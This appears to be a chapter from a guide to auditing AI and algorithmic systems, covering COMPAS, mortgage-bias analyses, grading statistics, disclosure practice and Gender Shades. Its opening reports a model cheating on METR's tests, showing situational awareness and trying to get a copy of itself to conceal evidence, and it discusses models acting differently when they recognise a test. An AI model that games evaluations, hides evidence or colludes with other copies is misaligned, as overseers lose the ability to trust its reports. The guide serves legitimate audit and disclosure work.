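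Clean results can be harder to interpret than bad ones. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. METR would be more worried if a later model misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR had observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had told it of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

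A bad result is usually more reliable than a good one, because a model that picks up signs of a test has an incentive to behave well. But a model might also do something harmful because it treats the scenario as fictional, where nobody would be hurt. A company that objects to a bad result on these grounds should be able to point to signs of this in the model's reasoning.

A model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Auditors can make recognition less likely by building tests from real tasks, such as those in donated agent logs, instead of invented scenarios. They can also run a paired test, giving the model the same task with and without signs of an evaluation and comparing how often it misbehaves. A difference shows that the signs affect its behavior. If there is no difference, the model may have recognized both versions as tests, or neither.

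If the company provides the model's reasoning, an auditor can read it for signs that the model recognized the test, though a model could recognize a test without writing that it had. An auditor with white-box access can also look for these signs in the model's activations. An outsider with neither kind of access should still report a result that shows no problems, but only as evidence of how the model behaved in situations it may have recognized as tests.

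### What to log

The checklist below draws partly on OpenAI's recommendations for evaluation reports. Auditors won't be able to complete every item from a consumer app, so they should mark what they couldn't find out instead of guessing.

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The exact claim, and whether it concerns the app, the API or a product built on the API | The company may say the test covered the wrong product |
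| Model name and version, subscription tier, reasoning level and any service between the auditor and the developer | Products with the same name can differ |
| Settings and thresholds, with dated copies of the company's advice on them | The advice may change after publication, as Amazon's did |
| System prompt, tools switched on, and whether the model used them | An answer without web search may be out of date |
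| Date, time, location, language, account age, stored memory and earlier conversation | The company or another auditor may get a different answer |
| Full prompts and outputs, including links, pop-ups, refusals and errors | A transcript of the text alone may omit a safeguard |
| Every run, including repeats and discarded attempts | Readers can check that the auditor didn't select the worst answers |
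| Answers to the fixed questions asked throughout the test | They may reveal an update partway through |
| Harness, number of attempts, token limit, time and cost | A larger budget might change the result |
| Grading rules, and the score under each reasonable way of counting cheating and refusals | The conclusion may depend on that choice |
| Whether the company knew which accounts were the auditor's | Special treatment is possible only if it could identify them |
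| Signs that the model recognized a test, and how the auditor looked for them | A clean result is weaker if the model knew |

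## Choosing a measure and answering the company's objections

An audit can test the right version of a system on good data and still end in an argument over which measure matters. The best-known example is the dispute over COMPAS. In May 2016, ProPublica reported that the software was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that made it, replied that it was not, and each side could support its answer from the same records.

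### From scores to error rates

COMPAS rates a defendant's risk of committing another crime from 1 to 10. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica filed a public records request with the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, and received scores for all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014 (*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*). The reporters kept only the 11,757 people scored before trial, because the county used COMPAS mainly to decide whether to release people awaiting trial.

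The reporters also needed to know what these people did next. They downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. Misspelled names and wrong birth dates caused some false matches. When the reporters checked a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75% were wrong.

ProPublica counted someone as reoffending if police arrested them for a new crime within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. The company, Northpointe, would have had trouble attacking this definition because its own guide says the score predicts a new offense within two years.

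For the main comparison, ProPublica treated a medium or high score ("higher risk") as a prediction that the person would reoffend. It could follow 7,214 people for long enough to see whether they reoffended, and 6,150 of them were Black or white.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
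| Low risk, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |

The false positive rate, the share of defendants with no new arrest whom COMPAS had rated higher risk, was 44.85% for Black defendants and 23.45% for white defendants. COMPAS made the opposite mistake more often for white defendants, rating 48% of those with a new arrest as low risk, compared with 28% of Black defendants with a new arrest.

Northpointe used the same counts but divided by a different total. Among defendants with a higher-risk score, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants had a new arrest, so a judge could read the score much the same way for both groups. Northpointe also accused ProPublica of neglecting the difference in base rates, or how often each group reoffended.

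A defendant who won't reoffend can use ProPublica's measure to see how likely COMPAS is to flag them anyway, while a judge with a flagged defendant in court can use Northpointe's to see how likely that person is to reoffend.

### Why both sides' figures can be right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two measures must conflict when groups have different base rates. Other researchers reached similar results at about the same time. The argument needs four quantities for each group:

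- p is the base rate, the share of the group with a new arrest.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people with a higher-risk score who had a new arrest.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people with a new arrest whom the score had rated low risk.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people without a new arrest whom the score had rated higher risk.

In a group of N people, Np have a new arrest, and the score correctly flags Np(1 − FNR) of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives, and dividing that by the N(1 − p) people without a new arrest gives the false positive rate:

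FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

ProPublica's counts fit this exactly, apart from rounding:

Black defendants: 1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720 ≈ 0.448

White defendants: 0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523 ≈ 0.235

The first factor depends only on the base rate, which was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so it is 63% larger for Black defendants. Even if Northpointe had adjusted COMPAS so that both groups had the whole sample's PPV (61%) and FNR (37%), the false positive rates would have been about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants.

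Suppose instead that Northpointe had given both groups the whole sample's error rates. A higher-risk score would then have meant about a 67% chance of a new arrest for a Black defendant and 56% for a white one. Northpointe said COMPAS avoided this kind of difference, which would have given judges good reason to take the score less seriously for white defendants.

The identity doesn't show that COMPAS was fair, because it doesn't establish which error matters more. That depends on what officials do with the score. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives everyone with a high score a longer penalty. If the extra penalty were 12 months, the 0.214 gap in ProPublica's false positive rates would mean that Black defendants who wouldn't reoffend served an average of 2.6 months more than white defendants who wouldn't reoffend (12 × 0.214). If a high score led to drug treatment instead, missing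 someone who needed it could be the worse mistake.

Broward County used the scores to help decide who stayed in jail before trial, so the false positive rate was a good measure of the harm ProPublica was investigating. But "biased" can also mean that COMPAS used race itself as a sign of risk, and a gap in false positive rates can't show that.

### What the critics changed

In September 2016, the criminal justice researchers Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp published the most detailed academic reply, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They reanalyzed ProPublica's data and found that similar shares of white and Black defendants had new arrests at each level of risk: 29% and 35% at low risk, 53% and 56% at medium, and 73% and 75% at high. They also found that COMPAS ranked people about equally well in both groups, with an AUROC of 0.69 for white defendants and 0.70 for Black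 defendants. These results support Northpointe's claim about what a score means, but they don't remove the gap in false positive rates.

Flores and colleagues also objected that ProPublica had reduced a three-level score to two categories by combining medium and high. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answers that Northpointe's guide says agencies take an interest in both levels. When ProPublica counted only high scores, as Northpointe suggested, the racial disparity grew, and Black defendants who didn't reoffend were three times as likely as white ones to get a high score.

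They had a stronger case against one of ProPublica's statistical tests. ProPublica based its conclusion that COMPAS performed differently across racial groups partly on a result with a p-value just under 0.06, which is weak evidence in a sample of more than 10,000 people. ProPublica could have made its case without that result.

Another objection was that Northpointe had developed the scales for people on probation or parole, not for people awaiting trial. That gives Broward County good reason to reconsider how it used COMPAS, but it doesn't justify leaving that use untested.

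*The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) disputes a different part of the investigation, ProPublica's use of regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. ProPublica had found that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher-risk score than white defendants of similar age, sex and criminal history. Rudin and colleagues argue that this result depended on a false assumption that scores fall at a constant rate with age. They infer from the lowest scores at each age that scores fall faster among younger people.

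The criticism is partly mistaken, because ProPublica's published model put defendants into three age bands instead of fitting a straight line to age. But the middle band grouped 26-year-olds with 44-year-olds. If the Black defendants in that band were younger on average, an effect of age could have appeared in the model as an effect of race. The 45% figure is therefore weak evidence that race raised anyone's score. This problem doesn't affect the false positive rates, which come from counting cases.

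Rudin and colleagues found that a model using only age was as "unfair" as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure, so a system that does not use race as an input can produce a similar racial gap. They recommend simple published models, which they say predict reoffending as accurately as COMPAS. When Northpointe replied that its guide described the score only informally, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) pointed out in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* that the guide contained an equation. An auditor who relies on a company's documentation should ask the company to confirm in writing that the documentation describes the actual calculation.

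The clearest mistake, which went unnoticed for three years, was in which defendants ProPublica included. Its criminal records ended on April 1, 2016, so it could follow people for two years only if the county had scored them by April 1, 2014. It correctly dropped people scored later who had no new arrest, but it kept 998 people scored later who had been arrested again. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found the error by plotting the number of defendants by score date.

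Without those 998 people, the share with a new arrest falls from 45.1% to 36.2%. The false positive rates stay the same, because they count only people without a new arrest. The positive predictive value falls from 63% to 55% for Black defendants and from 59% to 49% for white defendants. So ProPublica's main finding still held, but the mistake had made COMPAS look more reliable than it was. Northpointe used the same data in its defense and missed the error too.

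No correction of this kind can fix the outcome data, which are records of arrests rather than crimes. If police arrested Black people more readily for the same behavior, the data would exaggerate the difference in base rates, and a high score could "mean the same thing" for both groups only because police had treated them differently. Flores and colleagues list the reliance on arrests as a limitation of their study.

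### The missing variable: mortgage lending

A company can also accept an auditor's measure and argue that something else explains the result. In 2021 The Markup investigated mortgage decisions using data that US lenders must report to the government. Lenders had dismissed earlier studies of this kind because the public data didn't include applicants' debts relative to their income, the size of their loans relative to the property's value, or their credit scores. By 2021 the government was publishing the first two.

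*How We Investigated Racial Disparities in Federal Mortgage Data* (Martinez, 2021) describes a new analysis of 2,433,071 applications from 2019 for ordinary home-purchase loans without government insurance. The reporters built a regression model with 17 variables, including race, income, debt, loan size and neighborhood. With the other variables held constant, lenders were 1.8 times as likely to deny Black applicants as white ones. The figures for Latino, Asian or Pacific Islander, and Native American applicants were 1.4, 1.5 and 1.7.

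"80% more likely" slightly overstates this result, because the model estimates odds rather than probabilities. If lenders deny 10% of white applicants, their odds of denial are 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 1.8 gives a denial rate of about 17% for similar Black applicants, which is 67% higher.

Trade groups replied that the analysis still lacked credit scores and left out government-backed loans, which the Mortgage Bankers Association's *MBA Statement on The Markup’s ‘Flawed Analysis’ of Mortgage Lending* describes as designed for borrowers with lower scores and small down payments. The complaint about loan types was weak because regulators also study government-backed loans separately, as CBS News notes, and white applicants were approved more often for those loans too.

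The complaint about credit scores was serious. A missing variable distorts a comparison between groups if it affects the outcome and differs between the groups even after the auditor has accounted for everything else. In a simple linear model, the distortion is

distortion = effect of the missing variable on the outcome × difference between the groups in that variable

Suppose Black applicants who otherwise look the same as white applicants have credit scores 30 points lower on average, and each 10-point drop raises the chance of denial by one percentage point. The missing scores would account for 3 percentage points of the gap in denial rates. If the measured gap were 7 percentage points, 4 would remain.

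The real figures suggest that credit scores did matter. For a large class of ordinary mortgages, the median score was 724 for Black applicants and 759 for white applicants. Lenders also cited credit history in 33% of denials for Black applicants and 21% for white applicants. But the federal regulator, which can see the scores, found higher denial rates for people of color when it held scores constant.

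#### Who kept the scores secret

The Real Deal's *Secret bias in mortgage algorithms hurts borrowers of color* (2021) reports that researchers couldn't get the scores because the industry had lobbied to keep them from the public. The regulator's stated reason was that a score might help identify an applicant. Either way, it was unreasonable for the industry to help hide the scores and then treat their absence as proof that nothing was wrong. But leaving out the scores distorts The Markup's figure no matter who hid them.

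Federal Reserve economists Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025) later used confidential data that included credit scores. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, they found that observable risk factors explained most of the racial gap in denials. A gap of 1 to 2 percentage points remained, at least partly explained by unobserved risk factors. The lenders' objection was therefore largely right about whether they treated similar applicants differently.

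It was less convincing as a defense of the whole system. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy about half of US mortgages, required a minimum credit score of 620 under a scoring formula that The Real Deal says favors white applicants. An auditor can hold that score constant to test whether the lender adds any discrimination of its own, but should not do so when testing whether the formula unfairly excludes people, because that would remove the effect under study.

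The public data also left out the underwriting software's decisions, which lenders' staff can override. The Markup could show a pattern in the final decisions, but not whether the software or the staff had caused it, so the data did not support headlines that blamed algorithms.

A company that has the missing variable can settle much of the dispute itself. Two of the lenders that The Markup named said their own analyses contradicted its findings, but one of them, Movement Mortgage, gave no specifics. An auditor can offer such a company the analysis code to run on its full records and ask it to release the totals. A refusal weakens the company's objection, though it doesn't prove that the company is hiding something.

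With a language model, the auditor can often avoid the problem by setting the missing variable. Bowen, Price and colleagues gave commercial models real mortgage applications from the same public data, but assigned each applicant's race and credit score themselves. They found strong evidence that the models made different recommendations for Black and white applicants. Credit scores couldn't explain the difference, because the researchers controlled them. The result doesn't show, however, that any lender used these recommendations.

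### How the disputes recur with frontier models

Companies raise similar objections to tests of frontier models, but the auditor usually has more choices to defend. ProPublica could look up whether police had arrested someone, but no public record shows whether a chatbot's answer was good.

#### What counts as a failure

How an auditor defines failure can decide the result, as it did when GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tests. The same problem arises with refusals, because a model should refuse to help with a bomb but not with chemistry homework. If an auditor sends only dangerous requests, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. The test should therefore include harmless requests that resemble the dangerous ones, and the report should give a separate error rate for each kind.

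Base rates matter again when a company uses software to flag dangerous conversations. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is dangerous, and the software catches 99% of dangerous conversations but also flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million conversations, it would catch 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and wrongly flag 9,999 others. The company could truthfully say that the software catches 99% of dangerous conversations, even if a critic correctly objects that 99% of the conversations it flags are harmless.

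The test set can hide this. If half of an auditor's test conversations are dangerous, the same software will be right about 99% of the conversations it flags. The auditor should not report that figure as if it applied to ordinary use, where dangerous conversations are much rarer.

#### Which baseline to use

Flores and colleagues defended risk scores partly by citing research that found they predict reoffending better than professionals' unaided judgment. That comparison helps courts decide whether to use any score at all. Rudin and colleagues compared COMPAS with simple models based on age and past crimes and found that COMPAS had no advantage, which helps courts decide whether to buy COMPAS in particular.

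In 2026, NPR compared chatbots with search engines when it tested them on foreign propaganda, but the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) had no comparison group when it got attack plans from four chatbots that year.

It is expensive to measure how much a chatbot adds to what people could do without it. Suppose 25% of people can complete a dangerous task (or a harmless substitute for it) with a search engine and 30% can with a chatbot. By the usual sample-size formula, an evaluator would need about 1,250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A small trial that finds no effect is therefore weak evidence that a model adds no risk.

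A company may prefer to compare its new model with models already on sale. This is a reasonable way to measure what one release adds, but it can miss the cumulative effect of several. If each of five releases raises people's success rate by 3 points over the one before, none looks alarming by itself, but together they raise it by 15 points. Evaluators can detect this by also comparing every model with the same fixed baseline, such as what people could do with a search engine in a particular year.

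Some claims need an absolute standard. If a company says that its chatbot is safe for children, showing that a rival's is worse doesn't support the claim.

#### Who grades the answers

In 2026 journalists graded the propaganda test, and a campaign group used AI to help classify Grok's images. A company can object that journalists are too strict, that campaigners want a high number, or that an AI grader makes systematic mistakes. It helps to have two people grade a sample of answers separately, without knowing which product generated them.

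Simple agreement between graders can mislead when failures are rare. Suppose two graders each fail 10% of the answers and agree on 90% of them. They would agree on 82% if they failed answers at random. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In this example, each grader confirms only half of the failures that the other found, so the grading rules need work.

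An auditor can also correct for a grader's known mistakes. If the grader wrongly fails a share a of the good answers and wrongly passes a share b of the bad ones, then

true failure rate = (measured failure rate − a) / (1 − a − b)

Suppose an AI grader fails 9.25% of a chatbot's answers. Experts check a random sample and find that the grader wrongly fails 5% of good answers and wrongly passes 10% of bad ones. The true failure rate is then (0.0925 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05 − 0.10), or 5%, a little over half the uncorrected figure. The correction depends on the accuracy of the experts' check. The auditor should estimate the grader's error rates separately for each product, because an AI grader may judge some models' writing more harshly than others'.

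#### Whether a possible output shows a likely harm

A company may accept that its model produced something dangerous but deny that anyone is likely to come to harm. The number of extra cases of harm depends on three things:

extra harm = number of requests × share that get a harmful answer × share of those answers that cause harm that wouldn't have happened otherwise

GAO's test showed that the second number is above zero for trained investigators. It didn't estimate the other two, so it can't support a claim about how many attacks chatbots will cause. Researchers could directly count Grok's sexualized images of real people. Publishing such an image without consent harms the person in it, so researchers need little further evidence to estimate the third number.

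The third number is hardest to judge when people review a model's output before acting on it. The engineer behind the "munchable" contracts tool defended it by saying that people reviewed its output. An auditor could test that defense by comparing the tool's list with the contracts staff canceled. If they canceled nearly everything on the list, the review changed little.

The objection is strong against an auditor who claims that harm is likely. It is weak when the company has claimed that its model never gives a certain kind of answer, because one confirmed example refutes that claim even if nobody acts on the answer.

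### Settling the measure before seeing the results

An auditor who tries enough measures will probably find one that makes the company look bad. With ten independent measures and a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. Companies can search for a favorable measure in the same way. The best protection is a written plan with one main measure, the reason it fits the harm under investigation, and the smallest gap worth reporting. The auditor can still report other measures, but should label them as secondary.

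Filling in the results table with invented numbers before collecting real ones helps an auditor see whether the measures are likely to conflict. For a risk score, the auditor can enter the expected base rates and use Chouldechova's identity to see how far the false positive rates would differ even if a high score meant the same thing for both groups. If a conflict is likely, the auditor can decide in advance what to conclude from it.

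The plan should also list the variables the company is likely to say are missing. For each one, the auditor can estimate how large its effect would have to be to fully explain the smallest gap worth reporting. If a variable could plausibly have an effect that large, the auditor should try to obtain data on it, set its value in an experiment or make a narrower claim.

An invited evaluator can ask the company to agree in writing to the measure, baseline and grading rules. An uninvited evaluator can take definitions from the company's published documents, as ProPublica did with its two-year limit. If a company has published its preferred measure, the auditor should include it.

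A covert auditor can prove that the plan came first without revealing it. They can publicly post a dated cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. When they later release the plan, anyone can check that it matches the hash.

Before the main test, the auditor should try the grading rules on a small batch of answers and then exclude that batch from the results. Someone likely to disagree should read the plan, and a second analyst should build the final dataset independently from the raw records. In Broward County, a second analyst who counted cases by date might have noticed that everyone in the data who was scored after April 1, 2014, had a new arrest. If the plan has to change after results start coming in, the auditor should record the reason and report the main result under both versions.

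## Publishing the findings and following them up

A plan written in advance stops an auditor from trying different analyses until one makes the company look bad, but it won't catch a coding error or a misread document. The company has the strongest reason to find such mistakes, so investigative newsrooms show it their evidence before they publish.

### The company's chance to reply

In her farewell letter, The Markup's founder, Julia Angwin, describes two checks on its data investigations (The Markup, 2023). Statisticians and subject specialists reviewed the method, and the company under investigation received the data, code and analysis, which she calls "adversarial review". The Markup never gave the company the article itself, because sharing a story in advance would be a firing offense in most newsrooms. It doesn't let donors or board members read stories early either.

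The company may not take up the offer. When The Markup and Consumer Reports analyzed a model that the insurer Allstate used, they sent the company everything they had sent to outside statisticians. The Markup reports that Allstate declined to answer detailed questions and raised no specific issues with the statistics. Such silence makes a later complaint about an obvious error less convincing, though it doesn't prove that the analysis is right.

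Reporters usually finish with a "no surprises" letter, which lists the main claims they plan to publish, asks for an interview and sets a deadline. *Seeking Comment for Your Investigation*, a guide from the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), says the time allowed ranges from a day to a month. The Panama Papers team gave four weeks. An audit with thousands of transcripts needs closer to four weeks, because the company has to rerun part of the analysis before it can respond usefully. The guide also recommends sending questions earlier, so that the letter doesn't look like an ambush, and asking the company to correct any wrong claim "with evidence".

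A company given notice of a story may delete web pages that support it, or send a pile of irrelevant documents to delay publication. If the story is about a chatbot, the company can change the chatbot, as Microsoft did with its search summaries after NPR shared its results. Auditors should therefore finish testing and save every output before they send the notice letter.

### The methods article

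The Markup published a methods article with many of its investigations, along with the data and code. Angwin writes that the methods articles often drew more visitors over time than the stories did. They included a section on limitations, where The Markup disclosed that it had no credit scores for its mortgage investigation. Three federal agencies still cited the analysis, which shows that admitting a gap needn't discredit a finding, though Federal Reserve economists later found that the missing scores mattered a good deal.

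ProPublica's experience with COMPAS is the best argument for releasing an audit's data. Without the files ProPublica published, Barenstein couldn't have found the error in its reoffending rates.

Code is less useful in an audit of a frontier model, because the company may have withdrawn the model before anyone reruns the test. Readers then need the transcripts and the grade for each one, so they can at least check the grading.

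### Coordinated disclosure in computer security

Security researchers also go to the company first, but so that it can fix a flaw before attackers learn of it. They set a deadline to keep the company from delaying. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days. If the vendor fixes the flaw in time, the team waits another 30 days for users to install the update. Willis (2025) announced a trial in which the team also says publicly, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product has it and when the deadline expires. The team withholds the technical details until then.

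This practice is well established for ordinary software. *Policy Pulse* (2026) reports that US, British, Dutch and Japanese agencies jointly advised vendors in July 2026 on how to run a disclosure program. AI researchers have had less guidance. At a 2024 workshop, Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind said that software testers had rules about whom to tell about a flaw and when, but that for AI flaws he simply wrote a paper and posted it online (Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024)).

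In 2025 Longpre and colleagues proposed a system for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes a standard report form, safe harbors for people who file reports, and a Disclosure Coordination Center that would publicly track known flaws and what developers did about them. The center matters because a flaw in one model often exists in others with similar training data or designs, and their developers may not learn of it if a researcher tells only one developer.

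*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as conditions or behaviors that allow a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A biased résumé ranking would count, as well as a security hole. But a biased ranking is harder to declare fixed, because the company may reduce the bias without removing it. An auditor who reports a failure rate of 30% should also state what rate would count as a fix and how to measure it.

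The same researchers surveyed 12 existing reporting systems. Nine allowed public disclosure and three allowed anonymous reports. There was little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors. Most forms asked only for the model's name, although developers said they also needed the version, the location and whether the user had reached the model through an app, an API or another product. FLARE-AI, the tool the researchers built, produces one report that can go to many recipients. At its release in July, it could deliver reports to only a few organizations (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*). An auditor who finds a flaw in five companies' models should probably still write to all five.

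#### What AI developers allow

At worst, a private report disappears. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) examines how developers handle jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. For jailbreaks that produce help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, OpenAI and Anthropic pay researchers through programs that require a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even flaws it has already fixed. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programs. Barton-Cooper emailed xAI in October 2025 with evidence that its model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

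Anthropic is stricter with other companies than with itself. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic aims from January 2027 to share details of serious flaws in other people's software after 30 days, and of lesser ones after 45, even if nobody has fixed them. Jailbreaks differ from software flaws because instructions for a weapon remain dangerous after the company has fixed its model. That justifies keeping the instructions secret forever, but not hiding that the jailbreak existed or how long the fix took.

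Anthropic has since opened a separate program for jailbreaks that help with hacking. Researchers don't have to sign a non-disclosure agreement, can publish once they have agreed on timing, and can tell other affected developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that the terms are better because of outside pressure, since the US government had reportedly suspended access to one of Anthropic's models over its hacking abilities.

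### When the details could help an attacker

An auditor who finds that a model ranks women's résumés lower can publish every prompt and answer. An auditor who gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent can't publish that exchange, but can still publish the model's version, the number of attempts and successes, the grading rules and the qualifications of the experts who judged the answers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that non-disclosure agreements similarly keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential. Researchers could still describe their work in general terms once the problem is fixed or a deadline passes, and could tell governments and other affected developers immediately.

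Readers then have to take the auditor's word for what the transcripts contain. The auditor can give them better evidence by having a second qualified group, such as a government institute, rerun the test from the full records and publish its own verdict. The auditor can also post a cryptographic hash of the transcripts, as it can for an advance plan, although the hash can't show that the original grading was right. If the method of attack is already public, the auditor can demonstrate it on a harmless request that the model has been told to refuse.

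A waiting period before publication helps only if the company can fix the flaw. A developer can't recall an open-weight model that people have downloaded, so the auditor has to decide whether publishing the details would do more to warn users or to help attackers.

Keeping sexual images of children may be a crime, even as evidence. Few of the 12 reporting systems gave any guidance on this. FLARE-AI doesn't accept such material and directs people to the authorities. Anyone testing an image generator should get legal advice about this before starting.

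### Gender Shades and the second audit

The best-documented case of an audit followed by improvement is Gender Shades, a study of software that predicts a person's gender from a photo. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru collected photos of members of parliament, roughly balanced by gender and skin tone. In May 2017 they ran the photos through products from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the Chinese company that makes Face++.

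Buolamwini and Gebru followed a procedure much like coordinated disclosure for *Gender Shades*. In December 2017 they sent the paper to the three companies they had audited, with the company names removed, and in February 2018 they published it with the names included. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019).

In the table, the gap is the difference between a product's highest and lowest error rates among the groups. In August 2018, all five products had their highest error rate for darker-skinned women and their lowest for lighter-skinned men.

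| Product | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |

All three companies named in Gender Shades released new versions within seven months, and IBM and Microsoft mentioned the paper when they announced theirs. This is better evidence that naming companies makes them improve than a comparison with Amazon and Kairos, which the paper did not name. Nobody had tested those two in 2017, so they may have been improving just as fast from a worse start. Naming several competitors at once may have helped, since none would have wanted to be the last to respond.

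The gains were also narrower than the table suggests. The auditors had not shared the photos, but the paper contained enough information to rebuild the set, so a company could have tuned its product to those photos. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, while the second audit found 16.97%. IBM had counted only answers above a 99% confidence threshold, much as Amazon did when it answered the ACLU. In 2019 a US standards agency tested 189 algorithms on a different task, checking whether two photos show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

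One of the remedies caused its own harm, because IBM built a more diverse collection of faces from Flickr photos of people who had never agreed to appear in a facial recognition dataset.

### Fixing only the tested example

In January 2026 the *Guardian* reported on health answers in the AI summaries that appear above Google's search results. Google answered questions about the normal range for liver blood tests with figures that weren't adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity or nationality, which could lead a sick person to think the results were fine. TechSpot reports that Google then removed the summaries for those exact questions, but that slight rewordings still produced them and several other misleading summaries stayed up. According to TechBriefly (2026), TechCrunch found that the rewordings no longer produced summaries either, hours after the *Guardian* published them. Google said it doesn't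 comment on individual removals and works on broad improvements.

Removing a summary stops it from misleading anyone, but doesn't show whether the system would now do better on questions journalists haven't asked. A larger study from that spring, *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of the summaries' claims. The study can't show whether the health answers improved, because it didn't retest the *Guardian*'s questions and an unsupported claim can still be true. xAI's fix for the Grok images was similarly limited because it reportedly didn't cover the separate app.

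Some companies and agencies have gone further. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes how Twitter, after acknowledging that its automatic image cropping was biased, stopped using it for most previews and invited outsiders to search the code for more problems. The Dutch student-grant agency gave outside auditors data on the risk profile it had used from 2012 to 2023 to select students for checks. The auditors found that the profile discriminated, and the affected students got redress.

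An audit can also make things worse by making a bad system look credible. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of DNA-analysis software, calls this "audit washing" and gives audits under New York City's hiring law as an example.

These cases don't show how often audits succeed, because people write up the audits that led to something. Even the successes are hard to attribute to the audits. Instacart ended the price tests that volunteers had exposed, but Rotterdam had dropped its welfare model before reporters tested it, and Upstart's monitorship ended in a dispute over adopting a fairer model.

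### Repeating an audit

A second audit can show whether a fix worked, but it may take as much effort as the first. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) spent about nine person-months trying to repeat earlier sock-puppet audits of what makes TikTok recommend a video. The old code no longer worked because TikTok's web pages had changed, and the researchers had to handle ads, live streams and hidden restrictions on their accounts.

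One of the earlier studies found that following an account affected TikTok's recommendations most. More than three years later, researchers found that how long a user watched had the strongest influence. This difference may not be due to a change in the algorithm. The researchers used data protection law to request their bots' records and found that TikTok may have ignored some of the bots' likes and follows. Choosing a different measure could also reverse the findings. The researchers concluded that results from a single audit often hold only for a short time.

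An auditor who plans to retest a system should leave some questions from the first round unpublished. The comparison will be much clearer if the second test includes those questions, the published ones, and reworded versions of the published ones. If a chatbot failed 40% of each kind at first and now fails 5% of the published questions but 38% of the others, the company has fixed little beyond the published examples.

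The auditor can also test some extra companies in the first round without publishing their results, which would have filled the empty cells in the Gender Shades table. Then

effect of publication = improvement at named companies − improvement at unnamed companies

If the failure rate falls from 20% to 8% at the named companies and from 20% to 15% at the others, publication accounts for about 7 percentage points of the named companies' improvement, assuming both groups would otherwise have improved equally. But the public gets no warning about the unnamed products, so this design doesn't suit dangerous flaws.

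### Incident records and who pays

Public records of incidents can show auditors where to look next. Deb Raji proposed a national reporting system whose records would help decide which systems to audit first (Stanford HAI, *Radical Proposal*, 2021). Several public collections now exist, including the AI Incident Database and one run by the OECD.

Such records help auditors find problems, but they are a poor basis for comparing companies, because a product with more reports may just have more users and nobody knows how many incidents go unreported. Menczer (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, argues that when a chatbot's medical advice harms someone, no record exists outside the platform and the user has no channel for reporting it. An auditor who found few medical cases in a database could therefore conclude very little about how often such harm occurs.

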